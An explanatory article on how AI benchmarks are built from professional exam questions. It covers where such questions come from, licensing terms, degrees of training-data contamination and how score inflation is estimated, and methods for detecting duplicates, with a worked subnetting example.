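# Building AI benchmarks from licensed exam material: contamination control, reformatting and expert validation

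## How exam questions become a benchmark, and what can go wrong

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models (programs that learn to write from very large collections of text) come from professional exams, such as those that accountants, network engineers and privacy officers take to earn a license or certificate. Certification bodies and test-preparation companies sell practice questions for these exams, and some governments publish past papers. Researchers collect the questions, clean them, sometimes reword them or change their format, then count how many a model gets right.

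Exam questions also circulate on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. A correct answer may therefore reflect knowledge of the field, or a copy of the question and its answer in the training data. Developers of the leading commercial models do not let outsiders inspect that data, so anyone assessing a score has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with how the makers built the benchmark.

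### Why exams attract benchmark makers

Building a benchmark from exam questions avoids the expense of having experts write new ones. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) turned the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams into a benchmark of 321 questions. They chose exams because domain experts write them and design them to distinguish levels of human competence, and they used only exams with a public answer key.

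Writing such an exam takes more work than people may realize. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes how a certifier first surveys practitioners about what the work requires, then has experts in the field write questions one at a time. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents two benchmarks built from Korean exams and argues that commissioning new questions from experts produces good benchmarks, but the expense hinders regular updates.

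Exams also come with a pass mark, which helps people outside the field understand a model's score. Certifiers most often set the mark with the modified Angoff procedure, in which a panel of experts estimates, for each question, the proportion of barely qualified candidates who would answer it correctly. Each panelist's estimates are added up, and the average of these totals is the panel's pass mark. Hong and colleagues could apply official criteria, which for most Korean licenses are at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, met them in 12 of 14 professions with its reasoning mode on. OpenAI's o1 had slightly higher accuracy but met them in only 10, because it fell below the minimum in individual subjects.

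Other pass marks are less certain than they look. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested models on privacy certifications whose scoring formula is secret. They say in one place that 85% correct is a sure pass, and in another that the pass mark is roughly equivalent to 66 to 83%. One open model, Llama 3 70B, scored 81.1% on the US privacy exam, so whether it passed depends on which figure is used. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, took their thresholds for the Chartered Financial Analyst exams from earlier studies. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, use the typical 80% pass mark of cybersecurity certifications as a "human expert baseline", although they also describe it as the minimum expected of a certified professional. An Angoff panel also sets its mark for particular questions, so applying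 that mark to a practice set or to reworded questions assumes that those are just as hard for people.

### The parts of an item

Test developers call a question, together with everything that belongs to it, an item. *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), from the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine (ACVIM), separates the stem (the information that sets up the problem) from the "lead line" (the question itself), but for simplicity "stem" covers both here. The stem is followed by the options, which consist of the correct answer, called the key, and the distractors, which should look right to someone who knows less. *Best Practices for Writing Test Items*, from the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA), adds a rationale, which explains the answer. Practice items often include one, but Margolis and colleagues note that certifiers are much warier of releasing explanations for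 live exams because they expose the content.

An invented item from computer networking has the stem "Which prefix length gives at least 50 usable host addresses with the fewest wasted?" An address in IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet protocol, has 32 bits. The prefix length, written after a slash, is the number of leading bits that identify the network. The remaining bits identify the machines ("hosts") on it. Each extra prefix bit therefore halves the block of addresses, as the table in *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006) shows. Machines cannot use the two addresses in each block whose host bits are all zeros or all ones. A prefix of length n thus leaves 2^(32−n) − 2 usable addresses, which agrees with the host counts in *Variable Length Subnet Table For IPv4* (Pummill and Manning, 1995).

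| Option | Addresses in the block | Usable by hosts | Compared with the 50 needed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /25 | 128 | 126 | 76 to spare | distractor |
| /26 | 64 | 62 | 12 to spare | key |
| /27 | 32 | 30 | 20 short | distractor |
| /28 | 16 | 14 | 36 short | distractor |

The /25 option is the tempting one, since it meets the first condition in the stem and fails only the second.

### Where the items come from

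Certifiers keep live exam items, the questions that count toward a license, in a secure question bank from which they assemble each exam. Benchmark makers normally get these items only after an authority publishes them, as Japanese and Korean authorities do. Secure items still leak. Margolis and colleagues describe a 2006 lawsuit that began when a proctor caught an employee of a bar-exam preparation company trying to carry test content out on scratch paper. Investigators uncovered about 100 stolen items, and the court found substantial overlap between the company's questions and the real exam.

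Benchmark makers can get exam questions from a certifier's official practice material or from the commercial question banks of test-preparation companies. Witherspoon and colleagues bought sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. These are not identical to the live exams but should indicate how a candidate would do on them. Patel and colleagues used the CFA Institute's own practice pack for the first two levels of its exam and mock exams from the test-preparation company AnalystPrep for the third. They warn that a company's questions may have less subtle distractors than the real ones. The license terms determine what a benchmark maker may do with either kind of material.

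*Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025), a study with 689 certification questions, argues that using proprietary, non-public material minimizes the risk of leakage. Patel and colleagues are more cautious about their own paywalled questions, because paraphrased reconstructions and discussions of them may appear in public text. Their caution seems right, since a paywall doesn't control what people post after they have read the questions.

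Dump sites are another source, where users post items said to come from real or practice exams, usually without permission. CompTIA's *Unauthorized Training Materials FAQ* lists such sites among the materials that can lead to a candidate losing the certificate. The Open Group, another certifier, warns that dumps are often inaccurate, incomplete or deliberately misleading. Keppler and colleagues nevertheless scraped their questions from ExamTopics, ITExams and Free-Braindumps because these sites have large question banks and update them frequently. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed because users share what they found difficult or surprising. Model developers can also scrape the same questions.

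### From raw items to a benchmark

A full construction runs through seven steps.

1. Obtain the items, by purchase, agreement, download or scraping. This choice largely settles how far the text has already spread.
2. Clean them. Makers repair broken text and drop items that cannot work, such as those whose picture is missing or whose stem gives away the key.
3. De-duplicate, which means finding and removing items that match each other or match text in a training corpus. No question should count twice, and as few as possible should be answerable from memory.
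4. Paraphrase. Usually a language model rewords each item, with the aim of keeping its meaning and key while breaking the match with any memorized copy.
5. Convert some items to a generative format, in which the model writes its answer instead of choosing an option. This takes away the lucky guess and the hints in the options, but somebody, often a second language model acting as judge, then has to grade the answers.
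6. Have subject-matter experts check the result. This belongs after steps 4 and 5 because both can introduce errors.
7. Release the items or withhold them. Publication lets others check the work and also puts the text where the next web crawl will find it.

Experts review the items late in the process because rewording and grading can both introduce errors, as the networking item shows. If the rewording drops "with the fewest wasted", /25 is as correct as /26. If a model answers the written version with 255.255.255.192, which is /26 in another notation, a careless judge marks it wrong.

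Few projects take every step. Keppler and colleagues removed duplicates, dropped drag-and-drop and picture questions, put the rest into one format and reviewed every answer key by hand. They did not reword anything, and they share the text only with qualified researchers on request. Sugiura and colleagues used one model to transcribe the official exam files and a coding agent to convert them. One author then spent about 12 hours comparing all 321 results with the source pages, and the team released the set. That comparison catches transcription errors, but the team relied on the examiners for the correctness of the answer key, which is reasonable for a national exam but would not be for an exam dump site.

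How much cleaning matters depends on the source. Hong and colleagues examined KMMLU, an earlier Korean benchmark built by crawling a site where people upload exam questions. They found that 5.36% of the test questions duplicated one another and that 1.88% of the data overlapped with a public collection of web text. An OpenAI model they used as an annotator flagged 7.66% of the test questions as faulty. Questions that leaked their own answer raised models' scores, and badly posed ones lowered them. The same team took the questions for KMMLU-Pro from the government's own files and found no overlap with the same web collection. That is encouraging, though developers may have trained on much more text than that one collection.

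### Degrees of contamination

Contamination is the presence in a model's training data of benchmark items, or of text that gives their answers away. It comes in degrees:

- An exact copy has the stem and options word for word, give or take formatting.
- A near-duplicate differs only in small changes. "50" has become "fifty", say, and the options stand in another order.
- A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words: a branch office has 50 devices, and the candidate must pick the subnet mask that leaves the fewest spare addresses. Hardly a word overlaps with the original.
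- An explanation that reveals the answer need not contain a question. A forum reply advising someone with 50 machines to take a /26, because 62 will fit, is enough.

Matching software finds exact copies of exam questions far more easily than it finds paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that this other material may remain after a developer has deleted the exact questions, and may still point to the right option.

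Using recent exams does not rule out contamination either. Every exam in JFinBench took place after all the training cutoffs reported by the tested models' developers. A training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the training data. Sugiura and colleagues still do not claim that their benchmark is free of contamination, because most developers report no cutoff, the reported cutoffs follow different definitions, and later rounds of training may use newer text.

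Learning the subject should not count as cheating. Pummill and Manning's table has been public since 1995 and contains all four host counts in the networking item. A model that learned subnetting from it did what a human candidate does. One way to distinguish learning from contamination is to check whether a text also helps with other questions. The table helps with the same question for 100 hosts (/25) or 20 hosts (/27), while the forum reply helps with little beyond the 50-host version.

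The line between contamination and legitimate study is hard to draw for narrow items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the text poses a more general problem. By that standard, a textbook exercise on finding the smallest prefix for any number of hosts is contamination, though a teacher would consider it ordinary homework. Their experiments do support some distinction between duplicates and related texts. Training an open model, Olmo 3, on duplicates of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while training it on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy. However, reasoning puzzles require little factual knowledge. On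 a knowledge exam, reading about the topic should raise the score, and that gain does not make the score less valid.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose the training data held a share c of a benchmark's items. Write a for the model's accuracy on the items it had not seen and m for its accuracy on the ones it had. The overall score is then

S = (1 − c)a + cm.

With a = 0.70, m = 0.95 and c = 0.20, the score is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. A model that should score 70% scores 75%, which would turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 72%.

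Contamination raises a model's score by S − a = c(m − a), where S is the reported score, a is the accuracy the model would have had without the leak, c is the share of items that leaked, and m is its accuracy on those items. A leak therefore matters most when it is wide and the model would otherwise have done badly. An outsider knows S and can at best guess c, but m cannot exceed 1, so a is at least (S − c)/(1 − c). If half the items had leaked, a model that scored 75% could have a true accuracy as low as 50%. The best model on JFinBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 95.8%, and under the same assumption its true accuracy would be at least about 92%. Near the top of the scale, contamination can add only a few points, but in this example it could still have halved the visible error rate.

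All this assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard. They may not be, because users of dump sites favor difficult items. If the model would have got only 60% of the leaked fifth right unaided, its score without the leak would be 68%, and the excess would be seven points instead of five. The excess would fall to three points if the leaked items were easier and the model would have got 80% of them right.

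The formula also holds only if a leak doesn't change a, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that it can. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Anyone who compared seen with unseen items would find m and a nearly equal and wrongly conclude that contamination had added nothing. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half, so the same comparison would have shown only part of the gain.

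## How benchmark makers obtained exam material, and on what terms

Makers of exam-based benchmarks have obtained their questions in five ways: working with the authority that sets the exam, buying practice exams, using questions held by a technology vendor, scraping dump sites, and having a language model write new questions from textbooks. The route affects how many people have already seen the questions, and so how large the leaked share c in the formula above might be. It also affects what the makers may do with the questions and whether others can check the result.

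### Working with the exam authority

The best-documented case comes from Germany, where an institute called IMPP runs the written state exams for medical students. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the first two of the three state exams. IMPP cooperated formally and is one of the institutions behind the paper. It supplied the exams from every session from 2019 to 2024, a total of 24 exams with 320 questions each. After the team removed the questions that IMPP had declared invalid, 7,485 of the 7,680 remained.

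Candidates can challenge a question after the exam, and expert committees then decide whether it should count. By cooperating with IMPP, the researchers obtained these rulings, so they never marked a model against an answer that the examiners had withdrawn. IMPP also supplied the share of students who answered each question correctly, based on almost 120,000 exam sittings. Earlier studies of the same exams had copied questions one by one from study platforms, which do not include those figures.

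Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 99.31% on the first exam and 98.37% on the second. Students averaged about 71% and 75% on the questions without images. Because the student figures covered each question, the team could also pick out the 128 text-only questions in the first exam that at most 30% of students got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 127 of them correctly. Of the 93 questions that at least two leading models missed, only 12 were among these 128. How hard a question is for people is therefore a weak guide to how hard it is for models, which is one more reason for care with pass marks that panels set for people.

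The team cannot release any of the questions, citing "legal, contractual, copyright, and examination-security restrictions", and only IMPP can grant access. However, exam-preparation services reproduce the questions under license from IMPP, and anyone who pays for a subscription can read them. The cooperation gave the researchers better data than subscribers have, but not newer questions.

### Buying practice exams

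Benchmark makers can buy a practice exam in a few minutes without a partner. Witherspoon and colleagues bought four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) on April 18, 2025. The exams on US privacy law, privacy management and privacy technology have 90 questions each. The AI governance exam has 100, but the team dropped one because it required answers in order. On the US privacy exam, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 93.4%, and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored 63.3%.

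The risk of exposure depends on when the IAPP wrote the questions and began selling them, not on when the researchers bought them. The sample exams were on sale before GPT-5's release in August 2025, possibly long before.

Patel and colleagues paid more attention to the age of their material when they assembled 980 questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. They took 540 Level I questions from the CFA Institute's 2024 practice pack, 176 Level II questions from its 2025 pack, and 264 Level III questions from AnalystPrep's 2025 mock exams. They chose recent sets to match the current curriculum and because they saw a greater risk of contamination in older ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I (the abstract mistakenly gives this as a Level II score), and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. On Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest multiple-choice score, 86.4%, and Gemini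 3.0 Pro had the highest written score, 92.0%, as graded by another model.

Bought questions make studies hard to compare. Patel and colleagues wanted to reproduce two earlier CFA studies, but the first had never disclosed its questions and the second had used a curriculum that the CFA Institute has since replaced. Calculations appear in 22.0% of their new Level I questions, compared with 42.4% of the first study's. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the written part of Level III in their test, compared with 46.2% in the second study. They attribute the gap to newer mock exams and a newer version of the model, but how much each contributed can't be determined without the old questions.

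Other researchers can at least buy the same products, which they can't do with a vendor's private set. But they can do so only until the seller updates them, as the IAPP does periodically.

### Using a vendor's own questions

Companies that make network equipment also certify the engineers who run it, so they own large stocks of exam questions. In *An Empirical Study of NetOps Capability of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Miao, Bai and colleagues (2023) built NetEval, an early benchmark of 5,732 questions on running computer networks. Of these, 5,269 are multiple-choice, about three quarters of them in English and the rest in Chinese. They came from public websites and from several equipment vendors that worked with the team.

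Miao and colleagues describe the two sources together and give no count for each, although questions from a public website and questions from a vendor's files would have had very different exposure. The other 463 questions ask for a short answer or a missing word. The team made some by removing the options from multiple-choice questions and used GPT-4 to extract others from technical standards, textbooks and Wikipedia. GPT-4 also got the best score on the multiple-choice part, 81% with a few worked examples in the prompt.

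The team's release policy is still a useful model. The team published the smaller sets of questions that developers use for examples and tuning, but only part of the test set. Anyone who wants a score on the full test has to ask the team to run the evaluation. This keeps many of the questions off the web, but people who ask for a score have to trust the team to run the test properly, and they cannot look at the questions their model got wrong.

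Cisco, one of the largest equipment makers, has a private set of its own, called Cert-QA. *HYVE* (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 3,524 questions, which range from entry to expert level. Some are multiple-choice with detailed feedback, and others are open-ended. HYVE is a Cisco system that reorganizes long machine-generated data, such as logs, before a model reads it. The team used Cert-QA mainly to check whether HYVE harmed ordinary question answering, and found that it did not. GPT-5's average grade stayed at 4.49 out of 5, and GPT-4.1's rose from 4.36 to 4.38.

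Cisco has published only a few sample questions from Cert-QA. Tan and colleagues call most of their datasets proprietary, but they do not say whether the Cert-QA questions came from live exams, from practice material or from staff who wrote them for the dataset. The detailed feedback suggests practice material, since certifiers are wary of releasing explanations for live questions. If so, paying customers may already have seen many of the questions.

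In-house questions raise a further difficulty when the company also trains models. Tan and colleagues report that Cisco's own model, trained on networking data, scored 91% on a set of expert-level certification questions, against 88% for GPT-5. They say the lead is consistent with the specialized training data. That may be so, but outsiders cannot check whether the data included exam questions or close variants of them. A company in this position could help by stating which of its question banks it kept out of training.

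### Scraping dump sites

CyberCertBench contains 437 scraped questions. Of these, 200 are about Cisco networking, 141 about Fortinet's security products, 53 about ISA/IEC 62443 (a family of security standards for industrial control systems) and 43 about industrial security in general.

Unlike most benchmark makers, Keppler and colleagues explain why they think they may use the material. They limit their use to "internal text-and-data processing for non-commercial scientific research" and add that they did not bypass any technical protection. In their conclusion they describe some of the benchmarks as publicly available, but only the code and evaluation scripts are public, and they share the questions only on request.

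The wording resembles an exception in European Union copyright law that lets research organizations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Lawful access is a stricter standard than not bypassing technical barriers, especially on a site whose users may have had no right to post the questions. The exception covers copying for research but gives no right to publish the questions, which fits the team's decision to withhold them.

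Withholding the questions does little to keep them fresh in this case, because they were on free websites before the team collected them and presumably still are. It does avoid putting another copy online with corrected answers.

### Writing new questions from books

Benchmark makers who cannot get permission to use exam questions can have new ones written on the same subjects. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) used questions based on two textbooks and some open course material from the Delft University of Technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 processed the sources a chapter at a time and wrote 5 to 12 questions on each chapter. Ermilov instructed the model to work from concepts and never copy sentences, because copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas. Ermilov published all 505 questions with their answers and explanations.

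This reasoning applies better to the finished questions than to the process of making them. Ermilov converted the books into text files and gave whole chapters to GPT-5.2. Copying a chapter means copying the author's expression, even if none of it appears in the questions. Whether that is allowed depends on national law and the terms that came with the books.

Ermilov tested 72 models in December 2025 on 505 new questions, which had the advantage of being almost certainly too recent for any of the models to have trained on. Gemini 3 Pro still got 504 right, so a model can get a near-perfect score without having seen the questions. Gemini may have learned the subject from these same textbooks.

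The length of the answer options may also have raised the score. In the first draft, the correct option was the single longest one in more than 55% of questions, where chance would give 25%. Ermilov lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the figure to 43.2%. Someone who knows no geology can still score well above chance by picking the longest option. Ermilov argues that comparisons between models remain fair because they all answer the same questions. That seems too generous, since the hint helps only the models that use it.

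Each question also has a low, medium or high rating for the risk that similar questions exist in training data. Ermilov presents these ratings as estimates that nobody can check directly. They also describe the risk before release, and the training data of any model trained on newer web text may include every question with its answer.

*Pro-QuEST* (Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues, 2026) compares new exam questions with real ones. Cisco gave the team 972 questions from the question banks of two certification exams, along with the official textbook for each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 641 new questions from four chapters of each book. The models in the study did consistently better on the new questions than on the real ones. The team classed between 32% and 43% of the new questions as easy, meaning that every small model answered them correctly, compared with 10.5% of the real questions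 for the entry-level exam and 15.9% for the advanced one.

One explanation is that the textbooks were in the models' training data. The review questions printed in the books offer a rough check, since they have been public for just as long. In the entry-level book, only 10.2% of them were easy, almost the same share as in the real exam. In the advanced book the figure was 30.6%, but that is based on just 49 questions. Gollapalli and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that models write easier questions. For the advanced exam, GPT-4o wrote questions asking for definitions much more often than the examiners did, and questions about the features of particular products only half as often.

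Questions written this way therefore reduce the risk of a direct leak but may no longer test what the exam tests. Comparing scores on them with the exam's pass mark would be a mistake. Cisco experts were still checking the new questions when the paper came out.

### Four permissions

A benchmark maker might run an exam question through a model, send it to another company for that purpose, reword it, or publish it. Each use may require separate permission, which buying a practice exam doesn't necessarily give. Sellers typically license practice material for one person's own study, and loading it into a testing program is a different use. Copyright law may still allow some of these uses without permission, depending on the country. Neither Witherspoon and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues mention any license terms when they describe the exams they used.

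Researchers can test a model without sharing exam questions with another company if they run it on local machines. Cirkel and colleagues did this with the open-weight models, which anyone can download. They could not run the commercial models locally, so they sent the questions, including images, to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whether those companies store the questions or train on them depends on each company's terms. Witherspoon and colleagues used eight of their ten models through a hosting service called Replicate, so the questions passed through an additional company.

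Some methods disclose more than the question. Cirkel and colleagues asked each model for a single letter and used a simple program to compare it with the key, so they could score answers without sending the key to anyone. Patel and colleagues needed a model to grade the written answers, and gave it the case, the question, the model answer and the marking scheme, which together amount to a complete item. Keppler and colleagues put five example questions before each question, and also showed GPT-5 samples of their questions to find out what made some of them hard. It is hard to see how this counts as "internal" processing.

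Rewording a question may not remove the need for permission. Nobody owns the fact that a /26 network has 62 usable addresses, and anyone may write a question about it. But many exam questions are built around a detailed case, with invented people and a particular sequence of events. A paraphrase that keeps the case and the options but changes most of the words may still count as an adaptation, which normally needs the owner's consent. The legally safest rewording is the one that differs most from the original, but a question changed that much may no longer have the same answer or be equally hard.

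Rights holders have most reason to refuse publication, since it can spoil a product they sell or an exam they plan to reuse. Teams that withhold a benchmark still often print a few questions in the paper. Patel and colleagues print five of their 980 problems, with correct answers, to illustrate GPT-5's mistakes. So few will hardly affect a score, but they are now public.

| Material | Outside services that received questions | Changes to the questions | What others can get |
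|---|---|---|---|
| German medical exams | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | none | nothing without IMPP's consent |
| IAPP sample exams | Replicate, Google | one question dropped | the exams, for a fee, until the IAPP updates them |
| CFA mock exams | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others | none | the practice products, for a fee; five problems in the paper |
| NetEval | OpenAI | options removed from some questions | the smaller sets and part of the test set |
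| Cert-QA | OpenAI | not stated | a few samples |
| CyberCertBench | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others | errors corrected, one common format | the questions, on request, for qualified researchers |
| FormationEval | OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, others through OpenRouter | new questions | everything |
| Pro-QuEST | OpenAI, Google | new questions beside unchanged real ones | code and prompts |

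Almost all of these projects sent questions to a commercial service, and the papers say much more about which service was used than about whether the owner of the questions had agreed. Consent is likely in the German case because IMPP formally cooperated. For a new benchmark, it is sensible to ask the rights holder about all four uses in writing before work starts, because a team that learns only at the end that it is not allowed to publish can no longer plan for outside checking.

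### Why a paywall says little about freshness

Several teams treat paid or private access as a sign that models have not seen the questions. Gollapalli and colleagues, for example, call Cisco's question banks proprietary and therefore unlikely to be in a model's training data. Yet Keppler and colleagues found 200 questions for Cisco exams on free websites. These may not be the same questions, and some may be inaccurate, but they show that people post a lot of material for these exams regardless of Cisco's own access rules.

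Subscribers can also write forum posts, flashcards and study notes based on what they have read. When thousands of people take an exam each year, many of them have a reason to do so. Cirkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out some overlap between the German exams and user-made study materials.

The owner can also sell the text to AI developers. Wiley, which publishes study guides for professional certificates, has reported tens of millions of dollars in revenue from licensing content for AI. Its totals do not show whether exam guides were included.

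A licensed sale to an AI developer would matter more than a leaked copy in some respects. The developer would get clean text with the right answer and explanation for each question, whereas a dump site might have a garbled version with a wrong key. The sale would also be harder to notice, because a researcher who searched the web for the questions would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that no model had trained on them. Benchmark makers could reduce this risk by asking the seller whether it has licensed the same material for AI training, though none of these teams reports doing so.

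A question behind a login is still less likely to end up in a general web crawl than one on an open page, and Cirkel and colleagues claim only this when they speak of reduced exposure. Private access does not prove that no questions leaked.

### From the origin of a question to what a model has seen

A careful construction report can establish where the questions came from and what the makers did to them, but not what a developer trained on. For CyberCertBench, any developer could have scraped all 437 questions. On the Cisco part, the best models reached or passed the 80% that Keppler and colleagues use as a professional standard. On the part about Fortinet's products, which came from the same kind of website, no model scored above 62.4%. Either developers had not collected those pages or the models had retained little from them. Keppler and colleagues suspect that training data contains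 little vendor documentation, which would explain the low scores but not why the dump sites didn't make up for the missing documentation.

Cirkel and colleagues used training cutoff dates to check for memorization. Three of the open-weight models they tested have stated cutoffs between the spring and fall exams of 2024, so they should have done worse in the fall if they had memorized the spring questions. On the first state exam, their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the second, it fell by between 1.0 and 3.4 points, but the accuracy of GPT-5.4, whose cutoff came after both sessions, fell by 3.8 points, so the fall exam was probably harder.

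This is only partly reassuring. The team says that all six confidence intervals comfortably include zero, but one runs from a drop of 7.2 points to a gain of 0.1. With a range that wide, a leak worth a few points could easily go undetected.

The team also checked whether models did better on older exams, which have had more time to spread. It found no consistent pattern across models. The strongest sign of a pattern was GPT-5.4's performance on the first state exam, where accuracy tended to be lower in later sessions (rank correlation −0.59). A leak would produce a trend in this direction, but the model's accuracy ranged only from 98.9% to 100%, so one or two questions per exam could account for it.

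Neither check would catch a paraphrase that students had shared soon after each exam. The comparison of spring with fall is also impossible for the three commercial models with the highest scores, because their stated cutoffs are later than the last of the 24 exams.

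## Searching training data and the web for the questions

An exam question's source and date don't establish whether a model was trained on it. A more direct check is to search for the question in the training data, or in the closest substitute available. Software compares each question with a large body of text and lists similar passages. How useful the results are depends on which text the software searches and what it counts as a match.

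### Three jobs under one name

People use the word de-duplication for three different jobs, and a team that has done one of them may not have touched the others.

A benchmark maker removes repeats within the benchmark. A set without repeats may still be all over the web.

A developer compares its training text with a benchmark and deletes the documents that match. Only someone who has the training data can do this. A team that fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on extra material, can clean that material but not the original developer's training text.

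People without access to a model's training data have to check the items against other text, usually a public web collection or whatever a search engine covers. A match shows that a developer could have trained on the question. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the question wasn't in the training data, because developers also train on text from other sources.

Whoever has both the training data and the benchmark can respond to a match by removing either the test item or the training text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a team that tried both. The team re-scored its models without the matching test items. It also deleted every matching row from a corpus of 630 million rows, 0.13% of the total, and trained new models on the rest. The paper concludes that a model trained this way "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". That claim is too strong,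 because the team searched for identical runs of 13 words, and one changed word can break such a run.

### From identical text to similar meaning

The software first normalizes the text, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) deleted everything except letters and digits and put the letters in lower case. Deleting this much could make two different networking questions look the same, because the network addresses 10.1.11.0 and 10.11.1.0 both become 101110.

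The simplest comparison checks whether two normalized texts are identical. It finds a copy of the networking item that is in capital letters or has an extra comma, but it misses any copy in which a word has changed.

Software looks for shared runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams, to find copies that have small changes or sit inside a longer page. The stem "Which prefix length gives at least 50 usable host addresses with the fewest wasted?" has 14 words, so it contains two runs of 13 words and ten runs of five. Suppose a web page has the same stem with "fifty" instead of "50". Both 13-word runs include this seventh word, so a search for 13-word runs finds nothing, but a search for five-word runs still finds five of the ten.

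Normalizing the text also affects what a search finds. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, reports removing common words such as "the" and standard exam instructions before searching for 13-word runs. The instructions would otherwise match thousands of unrelated pages. But without "which", "at", "with" and "the", the networking stem has only ten words left. A 13-word match would have to include words from its options, so the search could miss a copy that lists them in a different order.

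An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Comparing embeddings can find rewordings that share no run of words with the original. It also finds many texts that only cover the same topic in the same style, so a person or a model has to check whether each candidate is a real match.

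The table shows the results of these methods on five texts that might appear in training data. The embedding column gives expected results, since the exact figures depend on the model that computes them.

| Text in the training data | Identical after normalizing | Shares a 13-word run | Shared five-word runs, out of ten | Embedding similarity | Verdict of a careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
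| The stem in capitals, with an extra comma | yes | yes | 10 | very high | same question |
| The stem with "fifty" for "50" | no | no | 5 | very high | same question |
| "A branch office has 50 devices. Which subnet mask leaves the fewest spare addresses?" | no | no | 0 | fairly high | same question |
| A forum reply advising someone with 50 machines to take a /26 | no | no | 0 | uncertain | gives the answer away |
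| The stem with "100" for "50" | no | no | 5 | very high | different question, with the key /25 |

The "fifty" and "100" versions share exactly the same runs of words with the original, but only one has the same key, so no threshold on word overlap can separate them. A judge would recognize the forum reply at once, but only if an earlier step had put it on the list.

Translated copies are even harder to find than reworded ones. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes training data translated into 36 languages, notes that translated benchmark items can go undetected by text matching and still raise scores.

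### Choosing a threshold

Every method except exact matching needs a threshold above which two texts count as a match. Lowering the threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false alarms. False alarms matter more to a benchmark maker, who may lose one of a few hundred expert-written items, than to a model developer, who loses one training document out of millions.

The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, required closer matches by changing the run an existing tool looks for from five tokens (words or pieces of words) to eight (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). When the tool finds such a run, it extends the match token by token and computes a score. The team deleted documents that scored 0.85 or higher. If each word is one token, every eight-token run of the networking stem includes the "50", so the "fifty" version would never be scored. The original setting of five would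 have caught it. The team acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrases or translations.

A newer approach is to search loosely for possible matches and then judge them strictly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA did this with the data for the later stages of training its Nemotron 3.5 models. The software reduced each training sample to its problem statement and compared it with every question in 30 benchmarks, using both n-grams and embeddings. A language model then labelled each of the closest pairs as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or harmless, and rated how serious the overlap was. The team deleted samples with a severe match. Only about 3% of the judged pairs were severe, so deleting every sample with a possible match would have thrown away mostly harmless text.

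NVIDIA also measured how much the method misses, which few teams do. The team made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, using 13 kinds of change that ranged from typing errors to paraphrases and translations. The team then mixed these with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered command-line tasks and 79.1% of the altered questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It wrongly flagged one unrelated question.

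Exam questions are more like the GPQA questions, and the judge missed about a fifth of those. In the real data, the team deleted 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the benchmark questions. A small share of the training data can therefore affect a much larger share of a benchmark.

Older methods are worse at catching reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published clean-up procedures, which removed few of the semantic duplicates the team had confirmed in real training data.

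### Cleaning one's own training data

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its question banks for reactor operators and many of the exams it had assembled from them. Hwang and colleagues used the banks to fine-tune Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and tested it on 14 exams given between 2015 and 2021. To keep the test questions out of the training set, they compared normalized question texts and deleted the 711 of 4,289 bank items that were identical to a test question.

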